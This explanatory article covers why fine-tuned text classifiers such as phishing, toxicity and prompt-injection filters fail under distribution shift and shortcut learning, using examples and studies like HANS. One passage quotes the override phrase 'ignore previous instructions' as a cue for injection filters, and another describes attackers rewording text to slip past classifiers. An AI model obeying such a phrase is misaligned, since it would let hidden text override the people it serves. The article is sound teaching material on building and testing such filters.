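# Why fine-tuned text classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs after passing their held-out tests

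## Fine-tuned text classifiers and the held-out test

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to catch phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), forums use them to hide toxic comments, and companies that run chatbots use them to catch prompt injection (instructions to a language model that someone has hidden in a document or web page). Developers usually build a classifier by fine-tuning a small language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on thousands of texts that people have labelled. They then test it on labelled texts held out of training. Scores above 95% are common, but a classifier with such a score can still fail badly on texts from a different website, year or kind of writer.

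### From a text to a decision

The small models are mostly encoders, which turn a whole text into numbers instead of writing new text. They are transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Most are modeled on BERT, which Google researchers built in 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base version with 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) and a large version with 340 million. RoBERTa, DeBERTa, DistilBERT and ModernBERT are later encoders with the same general design.

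The Hugging Face tutorial *Behind the pipeline* shows how a DistilBERT model fine-tuned to tell positive from negative sentiment processes the sentence "I hate this so much!" A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Hate" becomes 5223 and the exclamation mark becomes 999. The tokenizer also adds a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end, so the sentence's six tokens become eight numbers.

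The model then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token. At this stage "hate" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from a component for its position. Each attention layer changes that by adding to every token's vector a weighted mix of the vectors of all the tokens in the text. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so the vector for "much" can take in a lot from "hate" and little from "this". BERT's base version has twelve of these layers. After the last layer, the vector at the classification token, often called the pooled vector, serves as a summary of the whole text.

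What remains is simple arithmetic. A linear head multiplies the pooled vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per class, which makes each class's raw score a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. For the example the raw scores are 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive". The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = Wh$$

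Here it gives 0.9995 for "negative" and 0.0005 for "positive". (Whether a score of 0.9995 also means being right 9,995 times in 10,000 is a separate matter, known as calibration.)

Someone still has to decide how to act on the score. With two classes, picking the class with the larger score amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. The operator of a phishing filter who especially wants to avoid false alarms may set the threshold at 0.9, which lets more phishing through.

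### What fine-tuning changes

BERT's weights come from pretraining on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The main task was to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the rest. This pretraining used no labels such as "toxic" or "fraudulent".

Fine-tuning starts from those weights, with a new head on top. For each small batch of labelled texts, the training program computes a loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the labelled class. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the example sentence is labelled "negative", the loss is 0.0005 and the weights barely change. If an annotator had labelled it "positive" by mistake, the loss would be 7.5 and the example would affect the weights much more.

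For two classes, the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, while the body has 110 million. Devlin and colleagues let all of them change, so fine-tuning also alters the word vectors and the attention layers. They made three passes over the training data and tried learning rates (the size of each step) between 0.00002 and 0.00005. The recipe has changed little since. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) reports three passes at 0.00003 for the 395-million-parameter ModernBERT-large, again with both body and head free to change. With much larger models, people often freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, a method called LoRA.

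The loss depends only on the texts and their labels. It has no term for why a text deserves its label, so training can lower the loss using any feature of the text that predicts the label.

### The random split

Before training, the developer shuffles the labelled texts and splits them into parts. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) split SST-2, a collection of phrases from film reviews, into 47,144 phrases for training, 10,102 for validation and 10,103 for testing, keeping the ratio of positive to negative phrases the same in each part. The developer uses the validation part to choose among versions of the model, for example to decide how many passes through the training data to make, and leaves the test part untouched until the end.

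What the test score estimates has an exact definition. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish the true risk of a classifier $f$, its average loss over the whole distribution $P$ of texts and labels, from the empirical risk, its average loss over a sample:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)], \qquad \hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

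If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. When the test texts are independent draws from $P$, the average loss on the test set quickly approaches the risk as $n$ grows. For example, BERT's test accuracy on SST-2 was 94.5% in Valdes Gonzalez's study, and with 10,103 test phrases the sampling error is about half a percentage point either way.

That estimate is precise, but only for $P$, the distribution of SST-2 phrases. A test set ten times as large would reduce the half-point uncertainty but still contain no product reviews or tweets. A random split can even overstate the classifier's accuracy within this distribution, because many SST-2 phrases are fragments of the same sentence, and shuffling can put one fragment in the training set and an overlapping one in the test set.

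The split also carries any flaw in how the data was collected into both halves. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as its healthy group. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. A random split would have put students and patients in both halves, so the held-out score would have been very high.

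### Accuracy, recall, false positives and AUC

Suppose a phishing filter meets 10,000 test messages, of which 500 are phishing.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (450 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 98.6%, but a filter that never flagged anything would still score 95%. Recall is the share of phishing that the filter catches, 450 / 500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 95 / 9,500, or 1%. Many papers also report precision, the share of flagged messages that are phishing (450 / 545, or 83%), and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 86% here. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each class.

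Unlike all of these measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen phishing message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The table shows only that the AUC is between 0.891 and 0.999. In 89.1% of such pairs, the phishing message is above the threshold and the harmless one is below it, so they are in the right order. In 0.1%, the order is reversed. In the remaining pairs, both messages are on the same side of the threshold, and their order depends on their exact scores, which the table does not give. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged, but a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.9 would no longer flag any messages.

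### Three kinds of shift

A held-out score predicts a classifier's performance in daily use if the texts there follow the same distribution as the training data. The probability of meeting text $x$ with label $y$, $p(x,y)$, can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the text times that of the label given the text, or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the label times that of the text given the label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

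Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a toxicity classifier trained on comments under newspaper articles might be used on video game chat. Annotators would give a particular sentence the same label in either place, but the chat is full of abbreviations and in-jokes that don't appear in the newspaper comments. The classifier can fail on the chat because it was trained only on the comments. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a similar example, the sentiment of posts on two social media platforms. A textbook correction gives extra weight to training examples that resemble the new texts. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that this works only if every kind of new text had some chance of appearing in the training data.

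The class proportions can change instead, so that $p(y)$ changes while the texts within each class look as before. Suppose the filter from the table is used at a company where 50 messages in 10,000 are phishing, not 500. Its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, so it catches 45 phishing messages and flags about 100 harmless ones. Accuracy rises slightly to 99.0%, but precision drops from 83% to 31%, and the security team now spends most of its time on false alarms. This shift is the easiest to handle because the operator can calculate the new proportion without any new labels. If $\pi$ is the share of phishing, the filter flags a share $0.90\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)$ of all messages. If it flags 1.445% of messages, the operator can solve for $\pi$ and get 0.5%.

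Last, the meaning of the label can change, which alters $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose a forum rewrites its rules so that insults aimed at politicians no longer count as toxic. The comments stay the same, but some labels that were correct under the old rules are now wrong. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives a starker case, in which the same sentence is labelled negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity. No amount of unlabelled text can reveal this sort of change, so somebody has to label new examples.

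The terms for these shifts are inconsistent. That 2022 review uses "label shift" for a change of meaning, while Dive into Deep Learning uses it for a change of proportions and calls a change of meaning "concept shift". Tamang and colleagues prefer "semantic shift" and include the appearance of classes absent from training. Moving a classifier to a new setting also tends to cause several kinds of shift at once. For example, moving a filter from email to workplace chat changes the wording and the share of phishing, and perhaps the policy too.

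In the examples above, the texts changed for reasons unrelated to the classifier, but an attacker writes a text because the classifier gets it wrong. A spammer whose message is blocked, for example, rewords it until it goes through. The distribution of inputs then depends on the classifier itself, which makes measured error rates less reliable than they are under ordinary shift. Under ordinary shift, a fresh random sample with labels gives an error rate that should hold for as long as the new conditions last. Under attack, 99% recall last month is weak evidence of recall now, since one sender who has found a gap can keep using it. Phishing and prompt injection are hostile by definition, so classifiers for them face attacks as well as ordinary shift.

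### Why small encoders are still in use

Far larger language models can sort texts into classes from a written instruction, with no fine-tuning. In 2026, the main reasons to use small encoders instead are lower cost and higher speed. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa and ran them on a rented server with two virtual processors and no GPU. He compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were given instructions but no examples, using prices from January 22, 2026. Two of the four datasets, IMDB (long film reviews) and AG News (short news items in four topics), illustrate the results.

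| Model | IMDB: macro F1 (%) | Median time (ms) | Dollars per million texts | AG News: macro F1 (%) | Median time (ms) | Dollars per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.7 | 235 | 12 | 94.1 | 108 | 6 |
| BERT | 93.4 | 480 | 25 | 94.4 | 197 | 10 |
| RoBERTa | 94.8 | 622 | 33 | 94.6 | 189 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 345 | 843 | 87.9 | 411 | 276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 1,313 | 1,175 | 91.4 | 1,435 | 441 |

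Across all four datasets, the language models cost between 37 and 107 times as much per text as DistilBERT. The speed advantage is smaller than the one to two orders of magnitude the paper's abstract suggests. GPT-4o took 1.5 to 4 times as long as DistilBERT, and on the long IMDB reviews it was faster than both BERT and RoBERTa. The encoder costs are calculated for a steadily busy server and exclude labelling, which for AG News means 120,000 training examples. Both language models have successors, so the exact ratios will become outdated. The F1 columns show held-out scores, and only the encoders had trained on texts from the same source as the test.

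The speed gap is much wider on identical hardware. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, fine-tuned models to sort patents and ran them all on one graphics card. ModernBERT-base processed 93 texts a second, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fewer than 5, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral fewer than 1. In their main comparison, the best of the language models they fitted with a classification head reached an F1 of 0.86, against 0.85 for ModernBERT.

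Making an encoder larger also improves it little beyond a certain point. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained encoders of six sizes on the same data. The average score on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, rose from 79.2 at 17 million parameters to 90.8 at 400 million, but only to 91.6 at 1 billion. The smaller models run on ordinary processors and edge devices, and Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, still call encoders "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing). A company can also keep such a model on its own machines, so private messages stay in-house and the weights change only when the company changes them.

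Download counts suggest the same, though they are a crude measure. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history. That figure covers all kinds of small models, including many that only index documents for search. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of BERT's base version alone in March 2025, more than six years after its release.

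## Why a held-out score can hide reliance on word cues

A held-out score is an average over every text in the test set, so it can be high even if the classifier is nearly always wrong on some small group of texts. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the texts and the classifier's accuracy within it is $A_g$, overall accuracy is a weighted sum:

$$A = \sum_g w_g A_g$$

When a word predicts the label, it points to the right label in a large group of texts and to the wrong label in a small group.

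### One cue, two groups

Suppose a company trains a phishing filter on emails, half of them phishing. The word "verify" appears in 95% of the phishing messages and is absent from 95% of the harmless ones, so its presence or absence agrees with the label in 95% of all emails. The other 5% contradict the cue. They include sign-up confirmations that ask the reader to verify an address, and fake invoices that never use the word. If the filter is right on 99% of the agreeing emails and 20% of the contradicting ones, its held-out accuracy is

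$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.9505$$

Then more websites start emailing verification codes, fraudsters switch to fake invoices, and agreement falls to 70%. Even if the filter does as well as before within each group, its accuracy is now

$$0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.753$$

Every further 10-point fall in agreement would cost another 7.9 points of accuracy, a tenth of the gap between the two groups.

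The test's margin of error does not reflect this. With 2,000 test emails, a score of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way ($1.96\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 2000} \approx 0.0096$). The score is therefore a precise estimate of accuracy at 95% agreement, but the company needs to know the accuracy at 70% agreement.

The test set does contain evidence of the problem. The filter misclassifies 80 of the 100 emails that contradict the cue, but only 19 of the other 1,900. A developer who split the results by "verify" would find an accuracy of 20%, give or take 8 points, on the contradicting emails. (This is the filter's worst-group accuracy, a measure the next section reports for real classifiers.) But the developer would have to think of splitting by that word, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. And if the cue agreed with the label 99.9% of the time, only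 about two of the 2,000 emails would contradict it, leaving very little evidence to find.

The held-out score can't separate this filter from a much better one either.

| Filter | Accuracy where cue agrees (%) | Accuracy where cue contradicts (%) | Overall, 95% agreement (%) | Overall, 70% agreement (%) | Overall, 50% agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 100 | 0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
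| Mostly cue | 99 | 20 | 95.05 | 75.3 | 59.5 |
| Mostly content | 96 | 77 | 95.05 | 90.3 | 86.5 |

The mostly-cue and mostly-content filters tie on the test, and a rule that checks only for "verify" scores just 0.05 points lower. At 70% agreement, the tied filters' scores differ by 15 points. Since each is wrong on 4.95% of the original kind of email, they can disagree on at most 9.9% of it. The test includes no workplace chat, so the two filters could disagree on every message there. Finding out which rule a classifier follows requires texts on which the candidate rules give different answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends labelling such texts once for each candidate cue and checking which set of labels the classifier matches.

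### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with about the same held-out performance. This is a problem only if the classifiers behave differently on new data, because the held-out test gives no basis for choosing among them. Which one the developer gets can depend on incidental details such as the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training texts and the starting weights of the head.

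D'Amour and colleagues give an example with only two unknown numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections initially grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits the early data as well as a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the epidemic's peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second. An encoder has far more unknowns. When D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT's large version that differed only in their random seeds, the copies had nearly the same scores on the held-out test but very different scores on tests designed to expose shortcuts.

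In other cases, a classifier scores higher on the held-out test by using the cue. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. A mark can reflect something the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate classifier on held-out photographs would use the marks. It would fail on patients no doctor has examined yet.

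The same can happen with "verify". Suppose the rest of an email suggests a 20% chance of phishing, or odds of 1 to 4. At 95% agreement, the word is 19 times as common in phishing as in harmless mail (95% against 5%). If the word is independent of the other evidence, its presence raises the odds to 19 to 4, an 83% chance of phishing, and the filter should flag the email. At 70% agreement, the word is only 2.3 times as common in phishing (70% against 30%). The chance of phishing is then 37%, and the filter should let the email through.

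In a structural case, making a classifier ignore the cue lowers its held-out accuracy. With underspecification, training could have produced a classifier that scores just as well without depending on the cue, and the difficulty is getting training to produce it.

### Why training fits the cue first

Training tends to fit a simple cue before anything more complicated, so it favors classifiers that rely on cues rather than choosing at random among tied ones. Each training text pulls on the classifier's raw scores with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the correct label. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5 for every email, so all emails pull equally hard. 95% of them pull the weight for "verify" in one direction and 5% in the other, so the weight grows quickly. A request that makes no sense coming from the supposed sender is a better sign of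 phishing, but recognizing it takes several words in combination. Until the network has learned to combine them, the pulls on the weight for any one of those words largely cancel out.

Soon the classifier gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever label the cue indicates, and the average loss has dropped 71%, from 0.693 to 0.199. Each email that agrees with the cue now pulls with a strength of only 0.05, while each of the few that contradict it pulls with a strength of 0.95. The two groups' pulls on the weight for "verify" cancel exactly, so that weight stops growing. The average pull per email has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, and only that remains for learning anything else. If only one email in a thousand contradicted the cue, the average pull would fall to 0.002.

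*Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2021) turns this leftover loss into a measure of how much a classifier must learn from a dataset beyond a list of known shortcuts. The measure is the uncertainty about the label given only the shortcuts, minus the uncertainty given the whole text. For the phishing emails, with "verify" as the only shortcut, it is at most 0.199, in the same units as the loss. If it were zero, a classifier could score perfectly without learning the task. The measure accounts only for shortcuts that someone has already listed.

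Simplicity bias is the tendency to fit easy features first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with that feature alone. In one of their artificial datasets, one feature needed a single piece and could give 95% accuracy, while other features needed four and could give 100%. The networks relied entirely on the simpler, less accurate feature. In another dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to tell the two classes apart, and the networks used only the digit.

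A recent proof shows how this happens when a classifier could use a combination of words instead of the cue. Suppose reviews contain only "good" or "bad", with or without "not" in front. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, and "bad" and "not good" are negative. If all four are equally common, no single word predicts the label, but the combination does. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network trained on data with this pattern, a cue that usually agrees with the label, and many irrelevant features. In reviews, the cue could be the name of a popular director. They prove that if the share of examples that contradict the cue shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of features $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that agree with the cue and 0% on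 those that contradict it. This happens even with roughly enough data for the same network to learn the XOR pattern if there were no cue.

In the early phase of the proof, the weights for the cue and for the combination both grow exponentially, but the cue starts ahead by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Once the network predicts from the cue, most examples have little further effect on the weights, so the weights for the combination nearly stop growing.

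With a fixed share of contradicting examples, the network can recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a simplified version with a single unit, in which a share $a$ of the examples agrees with the cue. The weight for the combination then grows at the rate

$$2a(1-a)\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $2a(1-a)$ is the average pull calculated above. The rate is 0.28 at 95% agreement and 0.014 at 99.9%, so at 99.9% the combination takes about 20 times as long to overtake the cue. In simulations of the full network with enough contradicting examples, it ended up classifying both groups correctly. It never dropped the cue, however. Some of its units responded to the combination and others still responded to the cue.

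*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for when a network learns a cue faster than the feature that defines the task, using an approximation that treats the network as nearly linear around its starting weights. The condition is $\beta_s(2a-1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ is the strength of the cue's signal, $\beta_c$ is the strength of the task feature's signal, and $a$ is the fraction of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. The cue has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the task feature at 95% agreement, and more than 2.5 times as strong at 70%.

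These results apply only loosely to a fine-tuned encoder, which starts from pretrained weights and may already represent negation and other grammatical patterns, so a combination that is hard for a new network can be easy for the encoder. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports 3,471 fine-tuning runs on tasks where a surface feature and a grammatical feature both fitted the training labels, apart from a few examples that contradicted the surface feature. The more text a RoBERTa model had seen in pretraining, the fewer of these examples it needed before it used the grammatical feature. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched to that feature when the contradicting examples made up 0.3% to 1% of the training data. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) also found that starting weights matter, since BERT and RoBERTa have the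 same architecture but learned shortcuts differently.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, found that BERT and DistilBERT learned shortcut words in the first steps of training, while the loss was falling fastest. However, they kept the encoder's weights fixed for the first of six passes through the data, so their early snapshot, taken after that pass, shows only what the newly added head had learned. They also looked at which words influenced BERT's decisions on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 66% of the pairs, at least one of the three most influential words was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with a label.

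### Are all word correlations spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in language understanding. They define a competency problem as a task in which no feature by itself carries any information about the label, so with two classes, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. They include sentiment analysis. A competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, and so judges the whole sentence.

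Real datasets fall short of this standard, and Gardner and colleagues model this as a result of selective collection. When dataset builders find a negative text containing "amazing", they reject it with probability $r$ and pick another. The share of positive texts among those containing the word is then $1/(2-r)$, which is 50% without selection and 95% with $r = 0.947$. This share does not depend on the dataset's size, so collecting more texts in the same way does not weaken the correlation, but it does make a weak one easier to detect. With $r = 0.1$, for example, the share is 52.6%. In 100 texts containing the word, that is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance, but in 9,000 it is five standard errors from 50%.

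The researchers tested the 28,000 words in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, and found that many correlated significantly with a class, including words as ordinary as "for" and "to". These correlations affected ALBERT, a small encoder fine-tuned on SNLI. For each class, the researchers gave ALBERT the 50 most strongly associated words and the 50 least associated, one word at a time. It assigned the class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most associated words. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, and the effect may differ in full sentences.

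The word "terrible" predicts a negative review because of what it means, and Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on such words is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Their standard is for testing whether a machine understands language, which is more than a filter's operator needs.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar that produces sentences like "the pizza was amazing" to show how hard it is to make every part of a sentence uninformative about its label. Pizza must get exactly as much praise as sushi, and exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must contain a negation. No real collection of reviews is like that. Eisenstein proposes asking what happens to the label when someone changes a word. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses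 it. The correlation between pizza and praise would disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza. Word meanings are more stable, so the correlation between "amazing" and praise should carry over better to new texts. The two correlations can look identical in the data, so telling them apart takes knowledge of the task.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes a word's relation to a label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits changes the text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label changes that label to the one being considered. A director's name is low on both, and a classifier should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, since a reader can't judge "not good" without it but learns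 little from it alone. "Terrible" has high necessity and fairly high sufficiency, though a review that calls a film "a terrible loss, beautifully told" is positive.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that context can alter the effect of almost any word, so nearly all words are spurious to some degree. Gardner and colleagues make a similar claim, but Joshi and colleagues' view leads to a different conclusion. Even an ideal classifier has to use "not" and "terrible", and a classifier goes wrong when it ignores the words around them.

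A filter in use should probably take word cues into account, since phishing messages often ask people to verify their accounts and prompt injections often contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions". It goes wrong when it treats these words as sufficient evidence of an attack, because sign-up emails and articles about prompt injection contain them too. An operator can measure this without deciding which correlations are spurious. A filter that is right on 99% of the emails where "verify" points to the correct label, but on 20% of those where it points to the wrong one, is treating the word as nearly sufficient.

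### The domain-adaptation bound

The phishing example assumes a particular change in the emails. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do under any change of distribution. For every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the classifiers that one network can represent with different weights,

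$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the source distribution $D_S$, which the held-out test estimates.
- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate on the target distribution $D_T$, the texts that the classifier meets in use.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two sets of texts are. For any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, one can compare how often they disagree on source texts and on target texts. This term is the largest difference that any pair can show.
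- $\lambda$ is the lowest total that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve when one adds its source error to its target error.

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. Their disagreement rate can rise by at most the divergence term from source to target, and the comparison classifier's own errors account for the rest of the possible increase in $h$'s error.

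In the phishing example, only the shares of the two groups change, by 25 percentage points, so the rate of disagreement between any pair of classifiers can change by at most that much. A rule based only on "verify" and a perfect classifier reach this maximum, disagreeing on 5% of the old emails and 30% of the new ones. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes a perfect classifier, $\lambda$ is zero, and the bound on the error in use is 4.95% + 25%, or about 30%. The mostly-cue filter's actual error is 24.7%, fairly close to the bound. The mostly-content filter has the same bound, because it has the same held-out error, but its actual error is 9.7%. The bound allows a large increase in error for both filters, so it can't be used to tell which one will have it.

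For many real shifts, the bound is too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training another classifier to tell source texts from target texts. Emails and chat messages are easy to tell apart by their greetings and signatures. If this other classifier correctly identifies 90% of each, the divergence term is at least 0.8 and the bound allows an error above 80%, even though greetings and signatures may have nothing to do with phishing. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes the looseness to taking the maximum over all pairs of classifiers, and describes a tighter version that fixes one of the pair as the classifier whose error is being bounded.

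Estimating the divergence from a finite sample also adds a term to the bound:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of unlabelled texts from each source, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. For a linear head on 768 fixed numbers, $v$ is 769. With 10,000 texts from each source, the term is about 4.9. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee puts no limit on it. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 45 million texts from each source, and fine-tuning the whole encoder would require even more because it makes the class far more flexible.

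The remaining term, $\lambda$, can't be estimated without labels from the new source, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. It can be large even if the texts don't change. Suppose a forum's new rules reverse the labels of 10% of its comments. The divergence is zero, but every classifier is wrong about each of those comments under either the old rules or the new ones, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%.

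The bound has to cover the worst case, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. It does not explain why classifiers with higher held-out scores often do better on shifted data too.

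## Experiments that add, remove or reverse a cue

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a cue by changing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes. Many of these experiments use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In MNLI, for example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", because the second sentence must be true if the first is. "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A pair is neutral if the premise says that someone lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis says that they have a house there, because they may or may not have one. The task suits experiments because grammar and logic mostly settle the right answer.

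### Word overlap and the HANS test set

When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the correct label in MNLI's training set is usually "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 such pairs labelled entailment and 261 with a different label, so predicting entailment from word overlap is correct 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A classifier can label those correctly by also using negation as a cue, which leaves 128 pairs as evidence against relying on overlap.

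McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. "Entailment" is the correct label for half of them. The pairs test for three versions of the shortcut. In the broadest, a model predicts entailment whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, so it wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". In a narrower version, the model predicts entailment only if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so it wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the narrowest, that run must also be a complete grammatical unit, so the model wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

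The pairs come from templates filled with a small vocabulary. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it, so a classifier can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd, like a book reading a student. Some pairs depend on how a verb combines with other words. In those cases, MNLI's training set contains at least 50 examples of the verb in each pattern the pair uses.

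BERT was nearly always right on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer. On most of the others it scored below 10%. Guessing would score 50%, because HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge"), BERT scored 0%. BERT can probably tell subjects from objects, though, since McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects.

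HANS alone cannot establish that a classifier relies on overlap, however, because all its pairs have complete overlap. A classifier that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence pair would get the same scores. To distinguish the two, researchers need pairs with different amounts of overlap.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the HANS test with 100 copies of BERT-base. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same MNLI pairs, differing only in the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI pairs they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The table shows their accuracy on five kinds of HANS pair where overlap points to the wrong answer.

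| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
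| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The 0% on swaps in the first HANS study was therefore bad luck, since scores on swaps varied widely between copies. On the first four kinds of pair, the held-out score does not determine how the classifier behaves. All 100 copies failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so a new random seed would not have helped there. No copy did well on the other four kinds either. A score of 66% on swaps is only modestly better than guessing.

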